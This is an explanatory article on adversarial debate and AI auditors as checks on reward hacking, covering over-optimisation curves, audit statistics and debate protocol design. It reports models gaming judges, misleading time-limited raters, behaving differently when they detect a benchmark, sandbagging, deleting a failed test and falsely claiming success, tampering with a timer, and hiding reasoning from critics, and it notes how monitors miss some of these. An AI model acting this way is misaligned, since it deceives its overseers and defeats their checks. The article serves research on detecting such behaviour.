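# Adversarial debate as a check on reward model gaming

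## Reward models, proxy gaming and debate

Adversarial debate is a proposed way of supervising an AI model during training. One model produces an answer, a second model argues against it, and a judge (a person or another AI model) reads the exchange and decides whether the answer deserves a reward. The proposal is a response to reward hacking, also called proxy gaming. Developers train large language models largely by rewarding outputs that an automatic scorer rates highly, and a model trained hard enough this way tends to find outputs that score well but that a careful person would reject. Proponents of debate hope that a second model rewarded for exposing flaws will point them out before the judge decides.

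### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, generates an output and receives a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. For a sum or a piece of code, a program can often compute the reward by checking the answer. No program can do this for a summary or a piece of advice, and people cannot read every output that a training run generates. Developers therefore use a proxy, a faster substitute for human judgment.

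Reinforcement learning from human feedback builds the proxy out of human choices. It usually starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate demonstrations written by people. Then come three steps:

1. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and human labellers mark which one they prefer.
2. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons. It is typically a language model altered to output a single number, and training pushes that number up for the responses people preferred.
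3. The policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model does the judging:

1. The policy writes a response to a prompt.
2. A second language model, the judge, reads the prompt and the response and gives a verdict, following written instructions about what to look for.
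3. That verdict becomes the reward, and the algorithm updates the policy.

In another version, the AI judge only replaces the human labellers, and developers train a reward model on its choices. The case for AI judges is largely practical. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which describes work at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. People can't review that much text as fast as training produces it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect today's AI systems to supply the reward for the next generation, while people design the rules and audit the results.

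Both methods use a proxy that measures its target imperfectly. A better verdict that is harder to obtain, such as a careful human review or a known correct answer, can serve as the reference judgment. A false approval is an output that passes the proxy but fails the reference judgment.

### Why a fixed proxy gets exploited

A few false approvals would do little harm if they stayed rare, but training makes them more common. When a proxy wrongly approves a bad output, the policy learns to produce more outputs like it. Wrongly rejecting a good output also loses some quality, because the policy then produces fewer outputs of that kind. Reinforcement learning thus acts as an unintended search for bad outputs that the proxy approves.

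Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated the problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. A robot that cleans more ordinarily uses more bleach, so a designer might reward it for bleach consumption. The robot can then get the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A learned reward model captures far more of what people care about than bleach consumption does, but Amodei and colleagues warned that it can be gamed too. A learned function over a very large space of inputs may have absurdly high values somewhere, and the policy needs to find only one such place. They added that the policy is a potentially powerful agent, while the reward function is a static object that cannot respond to attempts to game it.

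The obvious remedy is a better reward model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says that this would work in principle, but that whether it can work in practice is arguably one of the biggest open questions about the approach. The paper distinguishes reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a reward function that wrongly gives high reward to bad behaviour, from reward tampering, in which the agent bypasses or changes the reward function itself. Debate targets gaming and offers little protection against tampering.

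Brown-Cohen and Kenton go further and hypothesise that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. Their evidence is that a single policy learned to fool the AI judge in every set-up they tried. All the set-ups used competition mathematics, so the general claim is plausible but unproven.

### The over-optimisation curve

In a typical training run of this kind, proxy reward climbs throughout, while real quality climbs for a while, peaks and then falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime past the peak, where true reward strictly decreases as proxy reward increases.

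Researchers had often seen this happen before anyone measured it carefully, because measuring it would have required human preference labels at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the proxies. Because the gold model could score any output without human labelling, they could track the proxy and gold scores together.

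They applied optimisation pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n outputs from it and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting policy they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to outputs. Writing $d$ for the square root of this divergence and setting the starting policy's gold reward to zero, they found that the gold reward followed

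$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-n, and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. In each formula $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors drag it back. Some calculus gives the turning points. Under best-of-n, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level about 2.7 times further out. (The second formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.)

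Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and it held when they checked it at n up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparison data both gave better gold scores, but below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also compared two policy sizes. The larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more, as gold scores for both sizes peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. A common safeguard, penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point, had about the same effect on real quality as stopping early, and the policy still reached no higher gold reward at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

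Their paper also contains an argument about what causes the fall. Suppose the proxy were true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score would then partly select for favorable noise, so quality would rise by less than the proxy predicted. If quality and noise had equal variance, half of each gain in proxy score would be a gain in quality. Quality would never fall, however, so the observed decline requires either less well-behaved noise or some further mechanism, such as a class of outputs on which the proxy is systematically wrong. The second possibility is encouraging for anyone who wants to build an auditor, because an auditor can find and point to a systematic error.

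The gold reward in this experiment came from another neural network, so the curves show how a small model's scores diverge from a large model's. They might diverge from human judgment in other ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. It scored the results by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's output, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted those win rates too. Correcting for response length, one of the simplest features to exploit, did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. Brown-Cohen and Kenton saw the same rise and fall with an AI judge, measured against known correct answers to mathematics problems.

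In an ordinary training run, a developer sees only the proxy score, which keeps rising even after true quality peaks. Finding that peak requires reference judgments, which the proxy was supposed to save the developer from collecting.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks. Among the newest models, the rate averaged over 25 scenarios was 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Such rates can change a lot with the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tentatively reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts in one trap environment, and in 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

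### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed helping a judge who misses flaws by adding a second AI with an incentive to find them. Two models see the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge, who may know much less than either model, reads the exchange and picks the model that said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, and each model trains to win as often as it can.

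Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge could start out knowing nothing about passports because each side had a reason to bring up whatever hurt the other. The debate is also shorter than a full comparison of the two places, which would cover beaches, prices and the weather in February, because it follows only the line of argument that both sides think decisive. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a master's move but can count the score after two masters have played the game out.

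Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the best strategy for both models is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and training should push them that way. But debate rewards the better liar on any question where a false argument is easy to make and tedious to refute. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings. They support it with an analogy from the theory of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later reduced the demands that this analogy places on the honest side.

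Their own experiment was very small. The judge was an image classifier identifying a handwritten digit from a few pixels, and the two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four, from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not invent them, whereas debaters using ordinary language can make false claims. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a judge can withstand a fluent and dishonest speaker.

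Debate also relies on a proxy. Human judges are too slow and expensive to decide every debate in a training run, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict their verdicts. They argued that this predictor could be weaker than the debaters, since judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. But it would still be a learned scorer with two models optimising against it, and a debater might learn to use capital letters or a confident tone because they win more rounds than accuracy does.

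### The auditor

The idea of training one AI to catch another gaming its reward is older than the debate proposal. Amodei and Christiano, who also co-wrote that proposal, sketched the idea with other colleagues in 2016, in a paragraph headed "Adversarial Reward Functions". A static reward function cannot respond to attempts to game it, so they suggested making the reward function an agent. It could search for scenarios that the system being trained rates as high in reward but a human labels as low. They compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to spot them. They said the checking agent would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks. They did not build such an agent, and the experiments they suggested for reward hacking dealt instead with agents that distort their own perception.

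Auditors since then differ in what they hand over when they find something.

A critic tries to convince the judge that a particular output is bad by naming the step that fails or the fact that is wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model writes a solution, a second attacks it, and the first replies before an AI judge decides. This reduced reward hacking on mathematics problems. A critic has the advantage of examining the specific output that is about to be rewarded, but its usefulness depends on how well the judge can tell a sound objection from one that is merely forceful.

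A searching auditor produces concrete examples of false approval by generating new outputs and looking for ones that the proxy approves but the reference judgment rejects, which is close to what Amodei and colleagues had in mind. A crude version uses best-of-n sampling, where people read the responses that the reward model scores highest out of thousands. Each confirmed case can be added to the proxy's training data. The search can also waste effort on false approvals that no policy may ever reach in training, such as a string of gibberish that the reward model scores highly.

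A classifying auditor reads an output and labels it with an estimate of whether its high score reflects good work or an exploit. The training process can then withhold or reduce the reward. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) pairs detection with mitigation in this way. Running a classifier on every output takes little compute compared with a debate or a search. However, it learns from examples of exploits, so it may miss kinds that were not in its training data, and once its training stops, the policy can optimise against it as it would against any other fixed scorer. A bare label also gives a judge nothing to check, whereas a judge can look up a critic's objection, recompute it or run it as a test.

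## Deciding what counts as a reward model failure and measuring it

Training an auditor, or testing whether it works, requires a rule for deciding which outputs count as failures. The simplest rule compares the proxy's verdict on an output with the reference judgment of that output.

| | Reference accepts | Reference rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy approves | Correct approval | False approval |
| Proxy rejects | False rejection | Correct rejection |

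False approvals usually do more harm in training than false rejections. In a simplified model, suppose each round of training multiplies the frequency of every kind of output by its approval rate, then rescales the frequencies so that they add up to one. If one exploit makes up 1 in 1,000 outputs and always wins approval, while everything else wins it 70% of the time, the exploit accounts for more than half of all outputs after 20 rounds. If the proxy instead always rejects one good style of answer, also 1 in 1,000 outputs, that style disappears after a single round, but other answers take its place and the policy is hardly worse. Real algorithms update less neatly. An exception is when the proxy rejects every good answer to some kind of question, such as an honest admission that the evidence doesn't settle it, because the policy can then earn reward on those questions only by giving a worse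 answer.

Reward models complicate the table because they output a score instead of a yes or no. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, dealt with this by comparing two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt $x$. Their basic test counts a failure when the proxy prefers one response and a "gold" reference prefers the other:

$$R_{\text{proxy}}(x,y_1) > R_{\text{proxy}}(x,y_2) \quad \text{while} \quad R_{\text{gold}}(x,y_1) < R_{\text{gold}}(x,y_2)$$

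Two similar responses can pass this test by chance, so the simulated experiments also used a stricter one. Under the stricter test, the bad response must score above the starting model's average on the proxy and more than 1.96 standard deviations below the starting model's average on the gold model. If the gold scores are normally distributed, that is roughly the worst 2.5% of the starting model's responses. An attack that swaps words for synonyms succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts under the basic test and on none under the strict one.

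### Quick human raters

The cheapest human reference is the judgment of a rater with a time limit. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder for such raters to spot. They paid up to $3 for a three-minute judgment on a reading question and up to $9 for a ten-minute judgment on a program.

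The reading questions came with passages of about 5,000 tokens. A model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced raters decided which answer was right. For programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged Python programs, and could write and run their own tests. Both tasks had better references than these judgments. Three to five readers without a time limit had settled each reading question, and an average of 34 tests checked each program.

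The team then trained the models against a proxy for human approval and had raters judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. They tried two reward models for the reading task, one built from judgments of similar arguments and one from general chat preferences. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study tended to write a few simple tests themselves.

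| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, raters approved more of the model's answers, but correctness barely changed. The raters worked as hard as before, using the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass every test a rater wrote, while those from the original model typically failed the first one.

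The training half of this study has serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the story. The policy saw only its opening, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model can't learn to answer correctly without that information, so it is unsurprising that this one learned to sound correct instead. When they fixed the missing text for the general reward model and also switched to a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign of reward hacking. They did not rerun the human study, the task-specific version or the full programming experiment, although they found truncated prompts in the programming task too.

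So the study is weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it is still decent evidence about raters. Under the same time limit, people approved 41% of one model's wrong answers and 65% of another's, and that difference doesn't depend on how the second model became persuasive. A rater's error rate depends partly on the model being reviewed, so a rate measured before training may not hold afterwards.

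*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related effect in what models write. Training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating above 80%. On a benchmark of marketplace conversations, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the study measured, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The study didn't measure whether people were misled, so it doesn't replace the disputed result.

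A definition that says only that "humans would reject" an output is therefore incomplete. It should also specify who judges the output, how long they have, what they can see and what tools they can use. For the reading task, a usable definition might require that at least two of three fluent readers reject the answer after reading the whole passage, with no time limit and no AI help.

### More time, AI help and experts

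Reading 5,000 tokens takes roughly 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, so three people reading an output of that length in full would spend about 45 minutes in total, compared with three minutes for a quick rater. They would catch invented quotations and answers that only a skimmer would accept, but they would still miss errors they lack the knowledge to recognize.

AI help is a risky way to improve a rater for this purpose, even if it looks cheaper. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from more than 420 people on questions about knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two likeliest answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions.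 Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. If the helper is the same model as the judge under audit, or a closely related one, the assisted rater will tend to miss the false approvals that the audit is meant to find.

Experts know things that ordinary raters don't, but they are scarce and still miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct assessments. They changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases without one. An audit that records only an expert's final rating could therefore miss doubts the expert had.

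Experts may also judge a trained model's outputs less accurately than human work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues this for AI-written research. Its reasons are that training on human feedback selects for work that looks correct to human judges, and that reviewers may have to check a lot of it quickly. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but its argument fits what happened to the quick raters.

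### Known answers and stronger models

A known answer, where one exists, is the most convenient reference because it only has to be written once, and each check after that takes almost no effort. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used known answers to measure gaming but kept them out of debate training, because the method is meant for tasks that have no answer key. Its judge assessed only the final answer, so a correct result reached by bad reasoning counted as a success.

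Program tests have a similar gap, since they check only the cases somebody thought to include. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* examined solutions to GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make software run faster. An AI detector, tuned on hundreds of hacks that people had confirmed, classed 30% of the solutions as reward hacks on average. The benchmark's correctness tests caught many of them but not all. *EvilGenie* (2025), another programming benchmark, combined hidden tests, AI judges, a check for edited test files and human review. It found that the best method depends on whether the aim is to limit the damage from hacking or to find every instance.

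Developers can also plant opportunities for cheating that a program can detect with certainty. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) contrasts this approach with its own after-the-fact audit, which makes errors that a purpose-built check avoids. However, planted opportunities can reveal only the kinds of cheating their designers imagined.

For open-ended work with no answer key, the remaining option is a stronger model. It costs much less than an expert and can label every output, as the gold model did in Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation experiments, but it will miss any error it shares with the proxy. Bukharin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA as the gold reference in their simulated experiments. They also attacked that model and two other leading reward models, and report success rates above 80%. The models gave high scores to responses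 with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. A gold model may therefore judge ordinary outputs well enough but optimised ones poorly.

The newest models are much better than earlier ones at finding errors, at least errors of a specified kind. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested AI models on research papers that evaluate public policies. On papers with one error each, the best models went from finding about 30% of errors to finding 99% in the eighteen months to July 2026. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 within a year. Models do less well when they have to judge overall quality. In *Tampered ML* (2026), frontier models compared two proposals for machine-learning experiments that differed by a single planted flaw. They often failed to pick the sound one, and they favoured specific, conventional-looking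 designs even when those features carried the flaw. A strong model is probably a better reference when it works through a list of possible defects than when it gives a general verdict. Either way, people should check a sample of its labels.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Once there are two verdicts on each output, a single number can summarise how well they agree. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells of the table. Write $TP$ for correct approvals, $TN$ for correct rejections, $FP$ for false approvals and $FN$ for false rejections. Let $n_a$ and $n_r$ be the numbers of outputs that the judge approves and rejects, and $n_g$ and $n_b$ the numbers that are good and bad according to the reference judgment. Then

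$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TN\,TP - FN\,FP}{\sqrt{n_a\,n_r\,n_g\,n_b}}$$

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and −1 means that the judge is always wrong.

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 outputs are good, and that the policy learns to game the judge without getting better at the task.

| | Before gaming | After gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs approved | 630 | 690 |
| Good outputs rejected | 70 | 10 |
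| Bad outputs approved | 60 | 240 |
| Bad outputs rejected | 240 | 60 |
| Approval rate | 69% | 93% |
| Accuracy of the judge | 87% | 75% |
| MCC | 0.69 | 0.33 |

MCC drops by half because the judge's verdict now carries much less information about quality. Accuracy also falls, to 75%, which is only slightly better than the 70% a judge would get by approving everything. The approval rate alone would suggest excellent progress.

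*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* defines reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) during training. One reason for using MCC is that it reflects both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected outputs, which matters in a debate because a critic can also persuade the judge to reject good work. Another is that an imbalance between good and bad outputs distorts MCC less than it distorts accuracy.

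A change in the share of good outputs still distorts MCC, which can mislead. If the policy really improves, so that 950 of the 1,000 outputs are good, and the judge still approves 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, as it did before gaming, MCC falls from 0.69 to 0.45 without any gaming. The share of bad outputs that the judge approves is worth plotting next to MCC, because it stays at 20% when the policy really improves and rises from 20% to 80% in the gaming example.

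### How many approvals to check

MCC requires reference verdicts on rejected outputs as well as approved ones. A developer who mainly fears false approvals can save effort by checking a random sample of approvals. If a fraction $p$ of all approvals were false, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives $p \approx 0.0099$, so a clean sample of 300 puts a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1% on the rate. In general, a clean sample of $n$ gives a limit of about $3/n$, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. A single false approval among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

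At the rates Wen and colleagues paid, 300 quick judgments on reading questions would cost at most $900 and take 15 hours. Three readers with no time limit would need about 225 hours.

The audit with quick raters also supports a weaker conclusion, because the calculation assumes that the reference catches every false approval. The quick raters approved 65% of wrong answers from one of the trained models. If the reference misses errors at that rate, finding no false approvals in a sample of 300 is compatible with a false approval rate of nearly 3%. This upper limit applies only to the policy that produced the sample, and may be out of date after another thousand training steps.

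### False alarms

An AI auditor can read every output, which avoids the limits of sampling, but it will also flag some good work. Suppose a policy games the reward model in 2% of 10,000 outputs, and an auditor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 180 of the 200 gamed outputs and 490 of the 9,800 others, so only 180 of its 670 flags, about 27%, are correct.

A base rate of 2% is realistic for some failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

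Whether 27% is acceptable depends on what happens to the flags. If every flag automatically removes the policy's reward, training punishes more than twice as many sound outputs as gamed ones. If a careful reviewer checks the flags instead, the reviewer reads 670 outputs rather than 10,000, and only 20 of the gamed ones are missed. This second check also makes it possible to reward an auditor only for confirmed failures.

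Hall and Thompson found the same trade-off in practice in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (October 2026). They had five models, including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, search logs of AI agents at work for misbehaviour. When they allowed false alarms on 5% of innocent logs, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Pushing the auditors to catch more produced more false alarms. A news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives a catch rate of about 98% for reward hacking and a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, which would mean that two flags in five were right.

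Most of the logs came from a dataset built and labelled by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models. METR's own best monitor caught 87% of reward hacking at the same false-alarm rate, which METR thought was about as much as its staff could review during an evaluation. The dataset has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so the gap between 87% and 98% is about eleven logs at most. METR found those examples through odd scores, keyword searches and AI classification, then had people confirm them, so a hack that none of these methods found would not count as a miss. The labels also cover all attempts to cheat, including failed ones, so they do not match false approvals exactly. In one obvious case, an agent asked to make some code faster tampered with the clock so that measured run times shrank a thousandfold, and a monitor still gave the log a suspicion score of zero.

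Subtler misconduct is even harder to detect. At the error rates in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), only about 1.6% of flags would be correct if 1% of transcripts contained sabotage.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate can correct for false alarms when their rate is known:

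$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

In the example of 10,000 outputs, the auditor flags 6.7%, and $(0.067 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05)$ recovers the true 2%. When failures are rare, this correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 6% instead of 5%, the same 670 flags would imply a true rate of only 0.8%. Developers therefore have to keep measuring the auditor's false-alarm rate on fresh outputs as the policy changes.

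## Choosing who argues, who judges and in what order

False alarms can do more damage in a debate than in an audit because the judge hears them as arguments. A critic that objects to everything may persuade a gullible judge to reject good work, which leaves the policy little reason to produce any. The important measures of a protocol are how often it leads the judge to approve honest answers and how often it leads the judge to approve gamed ones.

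### When honesty pays

Suppose the policy can give either an honest answer or a gamed one, and gets a reward of 1 if the judge approves the answer and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is then the approval rate.

| | Honest answers approved | Gamed answers approved | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 80% | 90% | Gaming, by 10 points |
| Critic exposes real flaws | 75% | 30% | Honesty, by 45 points |
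| Judge believes any critique | 35% | 40% | Gaming, by 5 points |

Write $h$ and $g$ for the approval rates of honest and gamed answers without a critic, and $\Delta_h$ and $\Delta_g$ for the amounts by which the critic lowers them. Honesty pays when

$$\Delta_g - \Delta_h > g - h$$

The critic has to lower approval of gamed answers more than approval of honest ones, and the difference has to exceed gaming's initial advantage, which is 10 points here. A critic that exposes real flaws lowers approval by 60 points for gamed answers and 5 for honest ones, a difference of 55. With a judge who believes any critique, the drops are 50 and 45, a difference of only 5, so gamed answers keep an advantage. A developer who tracked only the approval of gamed answers would think this last arrangement worked well, since the rate fell from 90% to 40%.

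The table assumes that the policy can always produce a good honest answer, but on hard problems it often can't. Say the judge approves 75% of correct answers, 30% of gamed ones and 20% of honest attempts that turn out wrong. If the policy solves a problem with probability $q$, an honest attempt is more likely to be approved than a gamed answer when $0.75q + 0.20(1-q) > 0.30$, which requires $q$ to be above about 18%. On harder problems, gamed answers would still be approved more often, even with the good critic. The rates also shift during training, so the condition has to hold throughout the run.

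### Design choices

The shortest protocol has two turns, an answer from the proposer and an objection from the critic, after which the judge decides. It takes little compute and prevents the proposer of a gamed answer from explaining away a sound objection, but it also leaves false objections unanswered. A rebuttal is worth adding if it saves more honest answers than gamed ones from rejection. For the gullible judge in the table, it would have to raise the approval of honest answers by over five points more than it raised the approval of gamed ones.

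Longer exchanges can also narrow the dispute until the judge has little left to decide. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a coding model that submits a large change to a program. The critic says one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding model traces through the function and defends it. The critic then points to a call to a software library, and the coding model cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge now only has to look up a version number.

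Current models may not be good enough for long debates. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal and is now chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that models manage only a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy decays. People can keep a debate going for dozens of turns. For now, the models' limit is a reason to prefer a critique and a single reply.

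If the critic is instructed to always attack, the judge learns nothing from the existence of an attack and has to rely entirely on its content. Suppose instead that the critic is free to agree, that half of all answers are gamed, and that it objects to 90% of the gamed answers and 20% of the honest ones. An objection then means an 82% chance that the answer is gamed, before the judge considers its content. However, a critic rewarded only when the judge rejects the answer has no reason to agree, whatever its instructions. A developer who wants honest agreement has to reward it. But if most answers are good, a critic rewarded for agreeing may stop looking for flaws, whereas one that must always attack has to keep looking.

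Private reasoning lets a critic test several objections and discard the ones that fail. It also lets a proposer work out where its answer is weak and hide that from its opponent. A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the same protocol, asked what happens if the first debater knows where the flaw is and the second doesn't. Irving replied that the two should be similar models and that the second should be able to read the first one's thoughts or context, so the first shouldn't be able to hide things. But if critics win by quoting the proposer's reasoning, training will probably favour proposers that leave the incriminating parts unwritten.

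The need for similar models is also the best argument for using one set of weights in both roles. The critic then improves whenever the policy does, whereas a policy can gradually learn to exploit a frozen critic. Irving compares this to training a Go program against one opponent of fixed strength. The program learns habits that beat that opponent, then loses badly to strong players. But a model that shares its opponent's weights also shares its blind spots, and what it learns in one role can affect how it behaves in the other. Training two copies of one starting model separately is a reasonable compromise, because they begin with the same knowledge and a developer can update, replace or roll back the critic alone.

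Developers also need to decide which turns to keep after training. Deploying only the proposer's first answer adds no computation, but that answer has to be well supported without the rebuttal. A proposer that expects a second turn could withhold supporting evidence until challenged, so users would never see it. Critique-only training avoids this because the proposer gets no second turn. Deploying the critic as well, for instance as a permanent code reviewer, keeps the check running on inputs unlike those in training, but requires running a second model on every answer. The case for deploying the rebuttal is weakest, since a model trained to defend its answers may also defend its mistakes when a user questions them.

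### What the complexity results promise

Theorists have tried to show that the structure of a well-designed debate makes honesty win, without assuming any particular approval rates. The 2018 debate proposal uses an analogy from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Its formal judge can do only a polynomial amount of work, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. With only one adviser, such a judge can settle problems in the class NP, where every "yes" answer has a short proof that is easy to check. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long.

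The debaters narrow their dispute to a single step by repeatedly halving it. One debater states the result of a long calculation and what the memory would contain at the halfway point. The opponent says which half contains an error, and they then split that half in the same way. In a calculation of a million steps, 20 rounds are enough to reach a single step, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. The judge then checks that step.

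The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. To know which half is wrong, the honest side may have to carry out the whole calculation, which a trained language model can't do if the calculation is exponentially long. The theorem also assumes perfect play, but real training runs stop well before finding the best strategy for both sides.

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 refinement, removed the need for unlimited computing power. One debater writes out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, and the other points to a step that is wrong. Because the argument is written out in full, the honest side can always win with a realistic amount of computing, and the judge still reads only a small part. But the coding model would have to document how and why each piece of its program works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. This requirement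 limits the result to a narrower set of problems. The main assumption is that a debater can spell out its reasoning in steps, which a language model may be unable to do when it reaches a correct answer through pattern recognition.

### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes found a serious weakness in halving-style debates while running experiments at OpenAI in which people argued about physics problems before a judge who had not seen the problems. Barnes's team fixed several flaws in the rules but then found one it couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained an error neither debater could locate. The honest debater could say only that the argument looked wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

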